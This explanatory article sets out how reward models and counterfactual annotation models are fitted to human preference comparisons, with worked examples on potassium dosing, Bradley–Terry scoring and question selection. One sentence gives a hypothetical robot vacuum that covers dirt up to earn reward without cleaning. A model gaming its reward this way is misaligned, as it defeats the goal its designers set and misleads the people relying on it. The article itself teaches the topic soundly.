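# Learning Reward and Annotation Models from Human Preferences

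## What is a reward model learned from preferences?

A reward model learned from preferences is a function that assigns a number to an action or an outcome, fitted to people's judgements about which of two things is better. People only pick the better of two robot movements, two summaries of an article or two treatments for the same patient. A statistical procedure then finds numbers that fit their choices as closely as possible. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward, a numerical score for what it does. A learned reward model replaces the rule that a designer would ordinarily write to produce that score.

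### States, actions and rewards

A clinician treating a hospital patient with low blood potassium can give an intravenous potassium dose of 0, 10, 20 or 40 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit for amounts of dissolved salts), and a blood test a few hours later shows the result. *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) sets the problem up this way, using the records of 1,622 patients at a Boston hospital.

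The *state* is what the clinician knows before deciding; Mandyam and colleagues describe it with 15 features, among them age, weight, heart rate and a blood measure of kidney function. The *action* is the dose. The *reward* is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the later blood level. It is 1 anywhere in the normal range, which they put at 3.5 to 4.5 mEq per litre, and outside the range it falls off as

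$$R = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{d}{2.5}\right)^2\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance from the level to the nearer end of the range. A patient who ends up at 3.0 earns 0.98.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. In an invented example, a dose of 20 mEq has an expected reward of 0.95 for one kind of patient, and a dose of 40 mEq has an expected reward of 0.85. A policy that gives 20 mEq with probability 0.7 and 40 mEq with probability 0.3 then has an expected reward of 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.92 for these patients. The *value* of the policy is its expected reward averaged over all patients.

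A hospital may want to use its old records to estimate the value of a new dosing rule before any patient receives a dose under it. The *behaviour policy* is how the hospital's clinicians chose the doses in those records. The *evaluation policy* is the new rule.

A problem with one state, one action and one reward is a *contextual bandit*. "Bandit" is an old name for a slot machine, and the context is the state. Most problems in reinforcement learning run longer. A potassium patient may need another infusion four hours later, and how much depends on what the first one did. The record of such a course, state after state and action after action, is a *trajectory*, and a short piece of it is a *segment*. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards along the way:

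$$J = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, three rewards of 1 in a row give a return of 2.71.

Once actions have later consequences, the immediate reward is a poor guide to whether an action was a good one. The quantity that researchers use instead is the *action value*, or Q-function:

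$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[J \mid s_1 = s,\ a_1 = a\right].$$

The action value is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$. A large dose might bring the level into range by noon but push it far too high by evening, after a second infusion. The reward at noon would be 1, but the later overshoot would lower the action value. In the one-step bandit nothing comes later, so the action value is the expected reward.

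### Why a reward is hard to write down

Two overlapping research groups wrote the potassium reward differently, even though it looks like an easy case. Under the formula above, a patient who ends up at 7.0 mEq per litre, a level dangerous to the heart, still gets a reward of 0.61. *CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) studied potassium dosing with records from the same database and gave a reward of 1 if the level was in range two hours after the dose and 0 otherwise. Patients at 4.6 and 7.0 would therefore both get 0, assuming the range again ends at 4.5.

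The choice between the smooth formula and the all-or-nothing rule can change which policy scores higher. Suppose one policy brings nine patients in ten to 4.0 and the tenth to 7.0, while another brings everyone to 4.6. The second policy wins under the smooth formula, 0.999 to 0.96, but the first wins under the all-or-nothing rule, 0.9 to 0. Neither formula is exactly wrong, but someone had to choose the shape of the curve.

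*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) traces the difficulty to four problems. First, combining several goals into a single number requires an exchange rate between them, which the designer may not know. Second, a program may maximise the reward without doing the job. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera sees no dirt may cover the dirt up. Third, designers often add reward for intermediate steps to guide learning, and then have trouble balancing this guidance against the goal. Fourth, some outcomes should be avoided no matter what, but an infinitely negative reward breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to choose a finite number. One study of cancer treatment used −60 for the patient's death, which *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012)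 cites as a striking example of how arbitrary such numbers can be.

Their own solution was to stop asking for numbers. They point out that a corner kick in football is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but hardly anyone could say by how much. Chess players have given this kind of feedback for decades. Annotators mark moves with symbols ranging from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move, and use similar symbols to evaluate positions. A reader can tell from these symbols that one position is better for White than another, but not what percentage of games White would win.

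Another way to learn a goal from people is inverse reinforcement learning, which works out what reward would explain their demonstrations. But this requires someone who can do the task well, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) adds that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. People can also score single actions, but this does not always work. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) gives the example of simulated bodies with many joints and no human shape, where a person can neither steer the body nor tell whether a single movement was good. The same person can often say which of two stretches of behaviour looks better when shown them side by side.

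A ranking carries less information than a set of ratings, because you can derive the ranking from the ratings but not the reverse. In general, it seems unclear whether people can reliably provide the extra information, as Wirth and colleagues say. For potassium, one could reasonably doubt that preferences are needed, at least for stating the goal, because clinicians know the range they are aiming for and both formulas above express it adequately. However, the records don't show the blood level that a different dose would have produced.

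### From psychological scales to language models

Turning comparisons into numbers is much older than reinforcement learning. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone gave 266 University of Chicago students 19 offences in all 171 possible pairs and asked them to underline the more serious offence in each. He reasoned in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927) that the degree of agreement measures the distance between two offences on a scale of seriousness. If 90 per cent of the judges call crime A worse than crime B, and only 55 per cent call B worse than C, then A and B are further apart than B and C.

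Thurstone then checked the scale against the students' answers. Seduction scored 2.27 and forgery 1.56. From these values and an estimate of how much judgements of each offence varied, he calculated that 83 per cent of the students should have judged seduction worse than forgery, and 82 per cent had. Other pairs fitted less well, with a few predictions off by 8 or 9 percentage points. He set the scale's arbitrary zero at vagrancy, the offence the students judged least serious, so that all the other values would be positive.

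The companion paper, Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), generalized the method. A judge comparing the same two samples of handwriting may prefer one today and the other next week. Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure how far apart samples are in quality, because judges often reverse their preference when two samples are nearly equal and rarely do when they are very unequal. Perfectly consistent judgments would
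 give the order of the samples but not how much they differ.

In 2011, two groups independently introduced comparisons into reinforcement learning, an approach that became known as preference-based reinforcement learning. Akrour and colleagues learned to rank whole policies, while Cheng and colleagues learned to rank the actions available in a state. Fürnkranz and colleagues developed the second approach into a formal framework in 2012. The framework required only an order among actions, not a number for each, and it allowed for pairs that nobody could put in order, such as two treatments of which one is more effective and the other less toxic.

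The dominant approach today produces numbers. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues replaced the environment's reward with a human overseer who compared segments of behaviour, and trained neural networks on those comparisons. A 2012 method also used comparisons of trajectories, but it required the ability to reset the system to any state. Christiano's group dropped that requirement, so their overseers usually compared segments with different starting points, which makes their preferences harder to interpret.

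Researchers then applied the method to language models, where the "action" is a piece of text and the judge compares two candidate texts. Work on summarisation in 2020 and on following instructions in 2022 made it a standard part of training, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues say it was decisive in directing those models towards what people want. They also note that the newer name now often has a broader meaning than the older one, covering corrections, ratings and advice in ordinary language as well as comparisons.

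### Reward models and annotation models

A *reward model* is a function that scores options and is fitted to judges' recorded choices between them. It may score an action in a state, a whole trajectory or a text. The usual procedure today assumes that each judge has a hidden score for every option and tends to choose the higher-scoring one, but chooses the lower one more often when the scores are close. In the most common version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two scores.

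Statisticians who evaluate policies use "reward model" to mean something else. In *CANDOR*, for example, it is a regression fitted to the doses clinicians gave and the rewards that followed, with no preference data. Unless otherwise stated, "reward model" here means one fitted to human judgements.

An *annotation model* predicts what a judge would say about an action that nobody took. If a patient received 20 mEq of potassium, the record shows the reward that followed but not what would have happened at 40 mEq. A clinician can say what would probably have happened, and that answer, expressed as a number, is a *counterfactual annotation*. Tang and Wiens (2023) worked out how to combine these annotations with logged data in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*. Because annotating every untried action takes so many answers, they proposed collecting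 some annotations, fitting an annotation model to them, and using it to fill in the rest. For the 1,622 potassium patients, with one decision each and three untried doses per decision, full coverage would take 4,866 annotations.

A reward model represents what people want to achieve, while an annotation model represents a judge's opinion about what an untried action would have done. If clinicians systematically overestimate how far 40 mEq raises the potassium level, an annotation model that reproduces their answers perfectly succeeds at predicting the judge but is still wrong about the patient. A reward model for the same task could accurately state the aim (to get the level into range and, above all, not overshoot) without including any estimate of what 40 mEq does.

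In the one-step case, however, the annotation for a dose has the same expected value as the reward for that dose if the clinician's answers are right on average. Tang and Wiens define a perfect annotation this way. Over several steps, the two differ because the annotation must also cover everything that follows the untried action under the evaluation policy. This makes it an estimate of the action value, which is much harder for anyone to provide.

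A model learned from preferences can serve as the reward that trains a policy, which is established practice. It can also supply counterfactual annotations, so that a hospital could use clinicians' comparisons to help judge a new dosing rule from old records. This second use has much less research behind it. Tang and Wiens mention it in a parenthesis about "learning reward/annotation models from human preferences", citing the 2020 summarisation work. They simulated all the annotations in their experiments and listed preferences among the kinds of annotation they had not explored. In *APRIL*, Mandyam and colleagues obtained annotations for the potassium problem by asking language models to predict the blood level after a different dose and putting the prediction into the reward formula, without using any comparisons. A clinician who says that 20 mEq would have been better than 40 for a given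 patient gives the hospital a useful ranking of the two doses, but does not tell it whether 40 would have earned a reward of 0.9 or 0.4.

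## What can people be asked to compare?

A hospital could ask a clinician whether 20 mEq of potassium would have been better than 40, which of two patients is in better condition, or which of two finished courses of treatment went better. Wirth and colleagues sort the literature this way, into preferences between actions, states and trajectories. In general, comparisons that require less knowledge from the person judging leave more for the algorithm to work out.

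### Two actions in one state

For an action preference, the judge sees one state and two possible actions. In the potassium problem, these are one patient's chart and two doses.

What the answer implies depends on how far ahead the judge looked. If the clinician thought only about the next blood test, then preferring 20 mEq to 40 means that 20 has the higher expected reward. If the clinician thought about the whole day, it means that

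$$Q^{\pi}(s, 20) > Q^{\pi}(s, 40)$$

for whatever policy $\pi$ the clinician had in mind for the later infusions. A clinician who expects a cautious colleague on the next shift might reasonably accept a larger dose now.

Wirth and colleagues favour asking people which action is better in the long run. A short-run preference applies only to its own state and can't be traded off against preferences in other states. Long-run preferences simplify the computation because the program can take the preferred action in every state. It doesn't have to assign credit to single steps, since the judge has already done so. But the judge has to predict the consequences of both actions, including at least one that was never taken.

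Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced the forecast with a simulator. Their algorithm works like this:

1. Start with a random policy and a sample of states.
2. In each state, try every action in the simulator and follow the current policy from then on. Repeat this several times. Each run is a *rollout*.
3. Compare the rollouts for every two actions. If one action does significantly better in a statistical test, record a preference for it. Otherwise record nothing.
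4. For each pair of actions, train a classifier that predicts from the state which of the two is better. The classifiers then vote to rank all the actions in a new state.
5. Make the top-ranked action the new policy and return to step 2, for up to ten rounds.

An older method recorded only the best action in each state, which wasted a lot of simulation. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart with nine possible forces, one force was significantly better than all the others in only 27 per cent of the sampled states, but at least one pair of forces differed significantly in 78 per cent. As the number of actions grew, the ranking method kept finding good policies, while the older one failed more often.

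Their second test resembles the potassium problem. A simulated cancer patient receives one of four chemotherapy doses each month for six months, and larger doses shrink the tumour but poison the patient. One course beats another if the patient survives only under the first. If the patient survives under both, the winner must be at least as good on final tumour size and on worst toxicity, and better on one of them. Many pairs of courses therefore have no winner. The program trained on 1,000 simulated patients. On 200 new ones, its policy ranked ahead of all four fixed doses and random dosing for survival, without anyone having to assign a numerical value to death. The experiment shows that an algorithm can learn from an incomplete set of preferences. It doesn't show that people can supply them, because no clinician judged any of the courses.

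### Two states

A clinician might say that a patient at 3.4 mEq per litre with healthy kidneys is better off than a patient at 3.2 with failing ones. As a long-run judgement, this means the first state has the higher expected return under good treatment. Wirth and colleagues consider this slightly easier than comparing actions, because the judge doesn't have to weigh one dose against another, but the judge still has to make a forecast.

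To choose a dose, the program needs a *transition model* as well as the answer. This model gives the probability of each next state after each action, so the program can choose the dose whose likely next state scores highest. For potassium, the records alone don't supply this model.

Short-run state preferences don't always show which combination of states is better. Suppose a clinician prefers a reading of 4.0 to one of 3.4, and 3.4 to 3.0. This doesn't settle whether one reading of 4.0 and two of 3.0 are better than three of 3.4.

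A good resulting state also doesn't prove that the action was good. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that chess annotators judge moves and positions separately. A brilliant move can leave the player in a poor position if every other move loses immediately, and a bad move that misses a checkmate can still leave a good position. Likewise, the best dose for a very sick patient may leave that patient worse off than a careless dose leaves a healthy one.

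In 2010, Zucker's group published an early algorithm for learning from state preferences. It starts from a set of compared states, fits a score to them and uses a planner to find a path through high-scoring states. The judge looks at the path and can pick any state along it for a further comparison, after which the program fits the scores again. The program learns more about the judge's preferences only if the judge volunteers these further comparisons.

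### Two trajectories

Suppose a clinician compares two charts of a day's treatment. Both start at 3.1, but the later readings are 3.6, 4.1 and 4.2 in the first chart and 4.4, 5.1 and 4.3 in the second. The clinician can say that the first course went better without forecasting anything, because the charts show the outcomes. This is why Wirth and colleagues call trajectory preferences arguably the least demanding for the judge. They are also the most widely used. The answer is usually taken to mean that the first course has the higher return, although a judge may be grading the decisions instead of the results.

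The answer doesn't identify which dose caused the overshoot, a difficulty researchers call the *temporal credit assignment problem*. Some algorithms avoid it by scoring only whole trajectories. Others assume that a trajectory's score is the sum of the scores for its steps, and fit the step scores to the judge's choices. This works only if the data include what the judge cares about. If a clinician marks a course down because the patient needed six blood draws, and the data don't include blood draws, the program will attribute the lower mark to something else.

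In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) use a cruder method that they find performs well. They estimate a score for each whole trajectory, divide it evenly among the steps, and then average over all steps of the same type. Suppose course A scores 3.6 over four steps, three in the normal range and one below it. Course B scores 1.2 over four steps, one in range and three below. Each step of A is then credited with 0.9 and each step of B with 0.3. An in-range step gets a reward of (3 × 0.9 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.75, and a below-range step gets (0.9 + 3 × 0.3) / 4 = 0.45. The order is right, but the gap is probably too small, because the even split gives A's one below-range step as much credit as each of its in-range steps.

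Comparisons also depend on where each trajectory starts. A patient who starts at 3.4 will usually have a better chart than one who starts at 2.6, whatever the doctors do. Wirth and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no algorithm that could handle preferences between trajectories from different starting states, but Christiano's group was collecting such comparisons that same year.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) built APRIL, one of the early algorithms for learning from comparisons of whole trajectories. It runs a policy and shows the resulting trajectory to a judge, who says whether it is better than the best one so far. APRIL groups sensor and control readings into clusters, describes each trajectory by the share of time it spent in each cluster, and weights the clusters so that preferred trajectories get higher totals. It then searches for a policy to show next, considering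 both how good the policy looks under the current weights and how the weights would change if the judge preferred it.

They tested this on the same cancer model, extended to twelve months and with any dose between zero and the maximum. Instead of a person, they used a formula that chose whichever course ended with the smaller sum of tumour size and toxicity. After 15 rounds, with one yes-or-no answer in each, the program did as well as inverse reinforcement learning, which had started from an expert's trajectory and needed only two rounds. Fifteen answers is very few, but people may need to give more because they get tired and sometimes contradict themselves.

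In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli asked a judge to compare short segments, typically of ten steps, that begin in the same state. Their program keeps a probability distribution over policies instead of learning a reward. It draws two policies and runs both, and the judge picks the run closer to the desired behaviour. The program then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of policies whose runs would resemble the preferred one, and finally adopts the most probable policy it has found. The method cannot be used with real patients because it requires resetting the system to any state.

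Formally, an action preference is a trajectory preference between two one-step trajectories that start in the same state. A method built for trajectories can therefore also use preferences between single actions, such as individual doses.

### Pairs, rankings, ties and strengths

A clinician who has read a patient's chart can rank four possible doses instead of choosing between two. The ranking gives a preference for each of the six pairs of doses. Because there are 24 possible orders, a ranking can carry up to $\log_2 24 \approx 4.6$ bits of information, compared with one bit for a single pair. Picking only the best of the four carries up to two bits.

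The advantage of ranking several options over comparing a single pair depends on how long the case takes to read. Suppose reading a chart takes a minute and each comparison takes ten seconds. Comparing one pair of doses per chart then yields at most 0.9 bits a minute. An efficient judge can rank four doses in no more than five comparisons, which yields up to 2.5 bits a minute. If the chart took only five seconds to read, the gap would shrink, with ranking yielding up to about 5 bits a minute and single pairs up to 4.

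Work on language models also supports offering more than two options. Kaufmann and colleagues cite one group that showed judges several texts at a time to spread out the effort of reading the context, and another that got better results from rankings than from pairs. But they warn that ranking is harder for judges. The choice of options matters too. In a robotics study they cite, picking the best of the program's top five proposals was much more informative than picking the best of a random set.

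In the pole-balancing task, Fürnkranz and colleagues found no clear difference between policies trained on several preferences per state and policies trained on the same total number of preferences with only one per state. This may not carry over to a hospital, because I expect real patients to vary more than poles do. Six preferences about one patient may therefore be less useful than one preference about each of six patients.

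Judges may also decline to choose, for different reasons. A dose of 0 and a dose of 10 mEq may be equally good for a patient at 3.9, which is a tie. Neither option may win overall, as with many of the chemotherapy courses. Or the clinician may be unable to tell because the kidney test is missing. Many systems record all of these answers as an even chance of preferring either option, which pulls the two scores together. That suits a tie, but when the kidney test is missing, it teaches the model that the two doses are equally good when nobody knows whether they are. Christiano's group therefore offered a separate "incomparable" button and discarded those pairs. Another group allowed no ties because it considered them too rare to matter.

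A judge can also say how strong a preference is, for example that 20 mEq is *much* better than 40. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that this can help. But it brings back some of the trouble that comparisons were meant to avoid, because "much better" needs an absolute scale, and two clinicians may not share one. Bewley and colleagues attribute the consistency of relative judgements partly to the fact that people don't have to hold such a scale in memory, where it tends to drift. Still, in one experiment a robot learned from preferences and optional ratings from 1 to 10 how to hand a bottle to a person who was sitting, walking or running. The results suggested that combining the two did better, but Wirth and colleagues wanted more tests with people before drawing conclusions.

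### Choosing the next question

Many pairs are not worth a clinician's time, because the answer is obvious or the two options hardly differ. The simplest approach is to choose pairs at random and accept that many will be wasted. Bewley and colleagues compared each new trajectory with a few random earlier ones and found this satisfactory.

A program can instead look for disagreement between models. Christiano's group trained several reward models, each on a different random part of the answers, and asked about the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. Wilson and colleagues applied a similar rule to policies. They drew two from the current distribution and asked the judge only if, when started from the chosen state, the two behaved differently enough.

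*Expected information gain* measures how much an answer should reduce the program's uncertainty about which model is right. If $n$ equally likely models give probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ that the judge will prefer 20 mEq to 40, and $\bar p$ is their average, the gain is

$$I = h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(p_i), \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Suppose two models both predict a 50 per cent chance for one patient. The answer is as uncertain as it can be, but the gain is zero because it cannot favour either model. For another patient, one model predicts 95 per cent and the other 5 per cent. The average is again 50 per cent, but the gain is 0.71 bits because either answer will strongly favour one model. Some systems choose the question with the highest average $h(p_i)$, which here is the one about the first patient, even though its gain is zero. Kaufmann and colleagues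 criticise this rule because it selects the questions that are hardest for a person to answer.

Wilson and colleagues tested a criterion similar to information gain. Their program asks the question whose answer is expected to shift its distribution over policies the most, weighting the shift from each possible answer by that answer's probability. They compared this with asking random questions on four simulated tasks. In Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley, it took more than 500 random questions to match 50 chosen ones. The two options in most random pairs looked almost the same, so the answers provided little information.

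The gain was small in two of the other tasks. A two-part robot learned to swing itself into a handstand after only 25 random questions, which left little to improve. In the bicycle-balancing task, every question started with the bicycle close to upright, where a bad policy soon becomes obvious. So choosing questions carefully helps mainly when informative pairs are rare. The tenfold reduction in questions may overstate the method's advantage, because the judge was a program that answered according to the same model of choice that the learner assumed. Selecting by expected shift also took about ten times as much computing as selecting by disagreement.

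Few rules for choosing questions consider the judge's effort. Of the roughly twenty works on choosing questions that Kaufmann and colleagues tabulate, only one takes it into account.

Asking for a comparison sometimes also has drawbacks beyond taking up the judge's time. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2026), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, study comparisons that change what happens next, as when a website shows a user two items and the items shown affect what the user looks for next. In every state, their algorithm compares a random pair with a small fixed probability and otherwise favours options that have done well. It scores an option by its chance of beating a random opponent, which works even if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

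They proved that, while it learns, such a program must do worse than the best fixed policy by about $H(SK/T)^{1/3}$ per episode once $T$ is large, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here $T$ is the number of episodes, $H$ the number of steps in each, $S$ the number of states and $K$ the number of options. Halving this loss takes eight times as many episodes. If the comparisons had no effect on the next state, the loss would be smaller by a factor of $H^{1/3}$, or half as large for an episode of eight steps. The extra loss arises because the most informative comparisons can also lead to bad states. A hospital that asks clinicians about old records avoids this extra loss, because the answers can't change what happened to those patients.

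## How does a ranking become a numerical reward?

Suppose ten clinicians read the same patient's chart. Eight prefer 20 mEq of potassium to 10, and six prefer 10 to 0. Nobody compares 20 with 0. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns these counts into a score for each dose. The scores predict the result of the missing comparison.

### The Bradley–Terry model

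The model gives each option $i$ a positive strength $u_i$ and assumes that a judge picks $i$ over $j$ with probability $u_i/(u_i+u_j)$. An option twice as strong as its rival wins two times in three. If you write each strength as the exponential of a score, $u_i = e^{r_i}$, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$, you get

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

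The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. Only the gap between the two scores matters. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* compares this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

Solving for the gap gives $r_i - r_j = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, the logarithm of the odds. 20 mEq beats 10 mEq eight times in ten, or at odds of 4 to 1, so its score is ln 4 = 1.386 higher. 10 mEq beats 0 mEq six times in ten, or at odds of 1.5 to 1, so its score is ln 1.5 = 0.405 higher. The comparisons determine only the gaps between scores, so we can set the score for 0 mEq to zero, which gives 0.405 for 10 mEq and 1.792 for 20 mEq. Adding gaps multiplies the odds, so the model predicts that 20 mEq beats 0 mEq at odds of 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1, or with probability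 6/7.

That prediction could be wrong. If only five clinicians in ten preferred 20 to 0, no three scores would match all the counts, and the best fit would be a compromise. The worst case is a cycle, where 20 beats 10, 10 beats 0 and 0 beats 20, say by eight to two each time. The best-fitting scores are then all equal, so the model predicts an even chance for every pair, although the clinicians had a clear preference in each. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says that cycles arise when different attributes decide different comparisons, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds that methods that can handle cycles do without a single score.

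### Where the randomness comes from

Why should disagreement follow a logistic curve? Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out the assumptions. Each option has a fixed true score, each annotator misjudges each option by some amount, and the annotator then picks whichever option looks better. With errors $\varepsilon_i$ and $\varepsilon_j$, the annotator picks $i$ when

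$$r_i + \varepsilon_i > r_j + \varepsilon_j, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \varepsilon_j - \varepsilon_i < r_i - r_j.$$

If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), their difference follows the logistic distribution, so the probability of picking $i$ is exactly $\sigma(r_i-r_j)$.

Thurstone assumed normally distributed errors, which means replacing $\sigma$ with the cumulative normal curve $\Phi$. For the three doses, this hardly changes the prediction. The gaps become 0.842 and 0.253, which add up to 1.095, so the predicted probability that 20 beats 0 is 86.3 per cent, compared with 85.7 under Bradley–Terry. Bewley and colleagues also found little difference in the result when they replaced Thurstone's model with Bradley–Terry in their own method.

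The two curves do differ for lopsided pairs. Suppose A beats B 95 per cent of the time and B beats C equally often. Bradley–Terry predicts that C beats A once in 362 comparisons, while Thurstone's model predicts about once in 2,000. A single careless answer favouring C over A would therefore shift Thurstone's scores more than Bradley–Terry's.

People make careless mistakes even when the choice is obvious, and neither curve allows for that. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* assumes that a judge answers at random 10 per cent of the time, so the predicted probability that the judge chooses the option with the higher reward never exceeds 95 per cent, however large the gap in reward.

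### Fitting the scores

With more than a few options, the gaps have to come from an optimisation. The *likelihood* of a set of scores is the probability that the model gives to all the recorded answers together. Maximum likelihood picks the scores that make it as large as possible. In practice, programs minimise its negative logarithm, the *cross-entropy loss*:

$$\ell = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \ln \sigma(r_w - r_l),$$

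where $w$ is the option the judge chose and $l$ the one the judge rejected. If the model gave the chosen option a probability of 0.9, that comparison adds 0.105 to the loss. If it gave 0.1, the comparison adds 2.303.

Write $p$ for the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice. The gradient of one comparison's loss is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r_w} = -(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r_l} = 1-p.$$

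A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount. That amount is proportional to $1-p$, so an answer the model already predicted with near certainty barely changes the scores.

For the three doses, every score starts at zero and the step size is 0.1. The model initially predicts five wins in ten for each pair. The 20 mEq dose won three more comparisons than predicted, so its score rises by 0.3. The 0 mEq dose won one fewer, so its score falls by 0.1. The 10 mEq dose won three fewer than predicted against 20 mEq and one more against 0 mEq, so its score falls by 0.2. After one step, 10 mEq wrongly ranks below 0 mEq, but the order is correct by the third step. Training settles when the predicted wins equal the actual wins, eight and six, at score gaps of 1.386 and 0.405.

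### When every answer agrees

Now suppose all ten clinicians prefer 20 mEq to 10. The loss from these comparisons is 1.27 at a gap of 2 and 0.067 at a gap of 5, and it keeps falling as the gap grows without ever reaching a minimum. The formula for the gap also gives infinity, because the odds are ten to zero and their logarithm is infinite, but ten clinicians agreeing is no evidence that 20 mEq is infinitely better.

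*ResponseRank* (2025) gives the general condition for maximum likelihood to determine the scores, up to a constant added to all of them. The comparisons must be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every option to every other. Here no chain leads from 10 to 20, because 10 never won.

The usual remedy is *regularisation*, which adds a penalty on large values to the loss. With a penalty of 0.1 times the squared gap, the best gap for the ten unanimous answers is about 2.8, which gives 20 a predicted win rate of 94 per cent. With 0.01 times the squared gap, the best gap is about 4.7 and the predicted win rate is 99 per cent. The clinicians gave the same answers in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of penalty.

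Christiano's group adjusted the penalty until the loss on comparisons kept out of training was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. They also assumed that some answers were random. This assumption limits the damage from one mistaken answer, but it doesn't stop the gap between rewards from growing when all the answers agree.

### Segments and full rankings

To use comparisons of segments, the same group added up the predicted rewards of the steps in each segment and put the totals into the formula:

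$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r(s^A_t,a^A_t) - \sum_t r(s^B_t,a^B_t)\Big).$$

They did not discount later steps, which amounts to assuming that the judge doesn't care when in a short clip something happens.

In the previous section, one course of treatment had three readings in the normal range and one below it, and the other had one in range and three below. If $x$ is the reward for an in-range step and $y$ for a below-range step, the totals differ by $(3x+y)-(x+3y) = 2(x-y)$. If judges prefer the first course eight times in ten, then $2(x-y) = \ln 4$ and $x-y = 0.693$. Each training update pushes the reward up equally for every step of the preferred course and down equally for every step of the other. The reward for in-range steps rises overall only because the preferred course has more of them.

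Rankings of more than two options need the Plackett–Luce model. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, describe it as a repeated choice: the judge picks the best option, then the best of those left, and so on. At each stage, an option's chance is its strength divided by the total strength of the options still available:

$$P(a_1 \succ a_2 \succ \dots \succ a_K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(a_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r(a_j)}}.$$

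The doses 20, 10 and 0 have strengths of 6, 1.5 and 1. A clinician therefore ranks 20 first with probability 6/8.5, and then 10 ahead of 0 with probability 1.5/2.5. Multiplying the two gives a probability of 0.42 for the whole order. With only two options, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

Many programs skip this formula and split each ranking into pairs. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, its 2022 model for following instructions. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that both methods converge on the true scores if the Plackett–Luce model holds and rewards are linear in known features. With enough data, the full formula is more accurate because the pairs from one ranking are not independent. In their simulations, the full formula gave smaller errors for rankings of four and nine options,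 and its advantage was larger with nine. Nine options may be too many for people to rank, though, and Zhu and his colleagues cite advice to ask for no more than seven.

Rankings can also reveal disagreements that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose half the clinicians rank the doses 0, 10, 20 and the other half 20, 10, 0. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if nobody had a preference. The full rankings show two camps, with 10 always in the middle. Myers's group wanted a robot to learn from people who disagreed about which shelf a banana belongs on. They showed that if each camp follows its own Plackett–Luce model, rankings of six options are enough to separate two camps in all but exceptional cases.

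### From three doses to a neural network

Giving every option its own score works when there are few options and many comparisons. Sun and colleagues give the example of a public contest with 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. In reward modelling, by contrast, each text typically appears in a single comparison, and the 1,622 potassium patients, with four possible doses each, would need 6,488 scores.

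The solution is to compute the score from a description of the option. In 1973, Springall made the score a weighted sum of features, which turns Bradley–Terry into ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features. Most reward models today use a neural network with one numerical output. In the potassium example, the inputs would be the chart and the dose. The program runs the same network on both options, subtracts one output from the other, and applies the loss above. It then uses the gradient of the loss to adjust the network's weights. An answer about one patient therefore changes the scores for similar patients, including those nobody has asked about.

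Several networks often work better than one. Christiano's group put its networks' outputs on a common scale and averaged them to get the reward. It also used disagreement among the networks to choose questions. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes a small setup with ten networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. After every new preference, the program trains them for ten steps on all the preferences so far. These networks are used only to measure uncertainty, and the final reward is a single linear model fitted to the same preferences.

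The usual check is *held-out accuracy*, the share of comparisons kept out of training in which the model scores the chosen option higher. Accuracy can be low because people disagree about which option is better. If half the new comparisons were between 20 and 10 and half between 10 and 0, even perfect scores would match the clinicians' choices only 70 per cent of the time. In the 2020 summarisation work, the researchers agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons.

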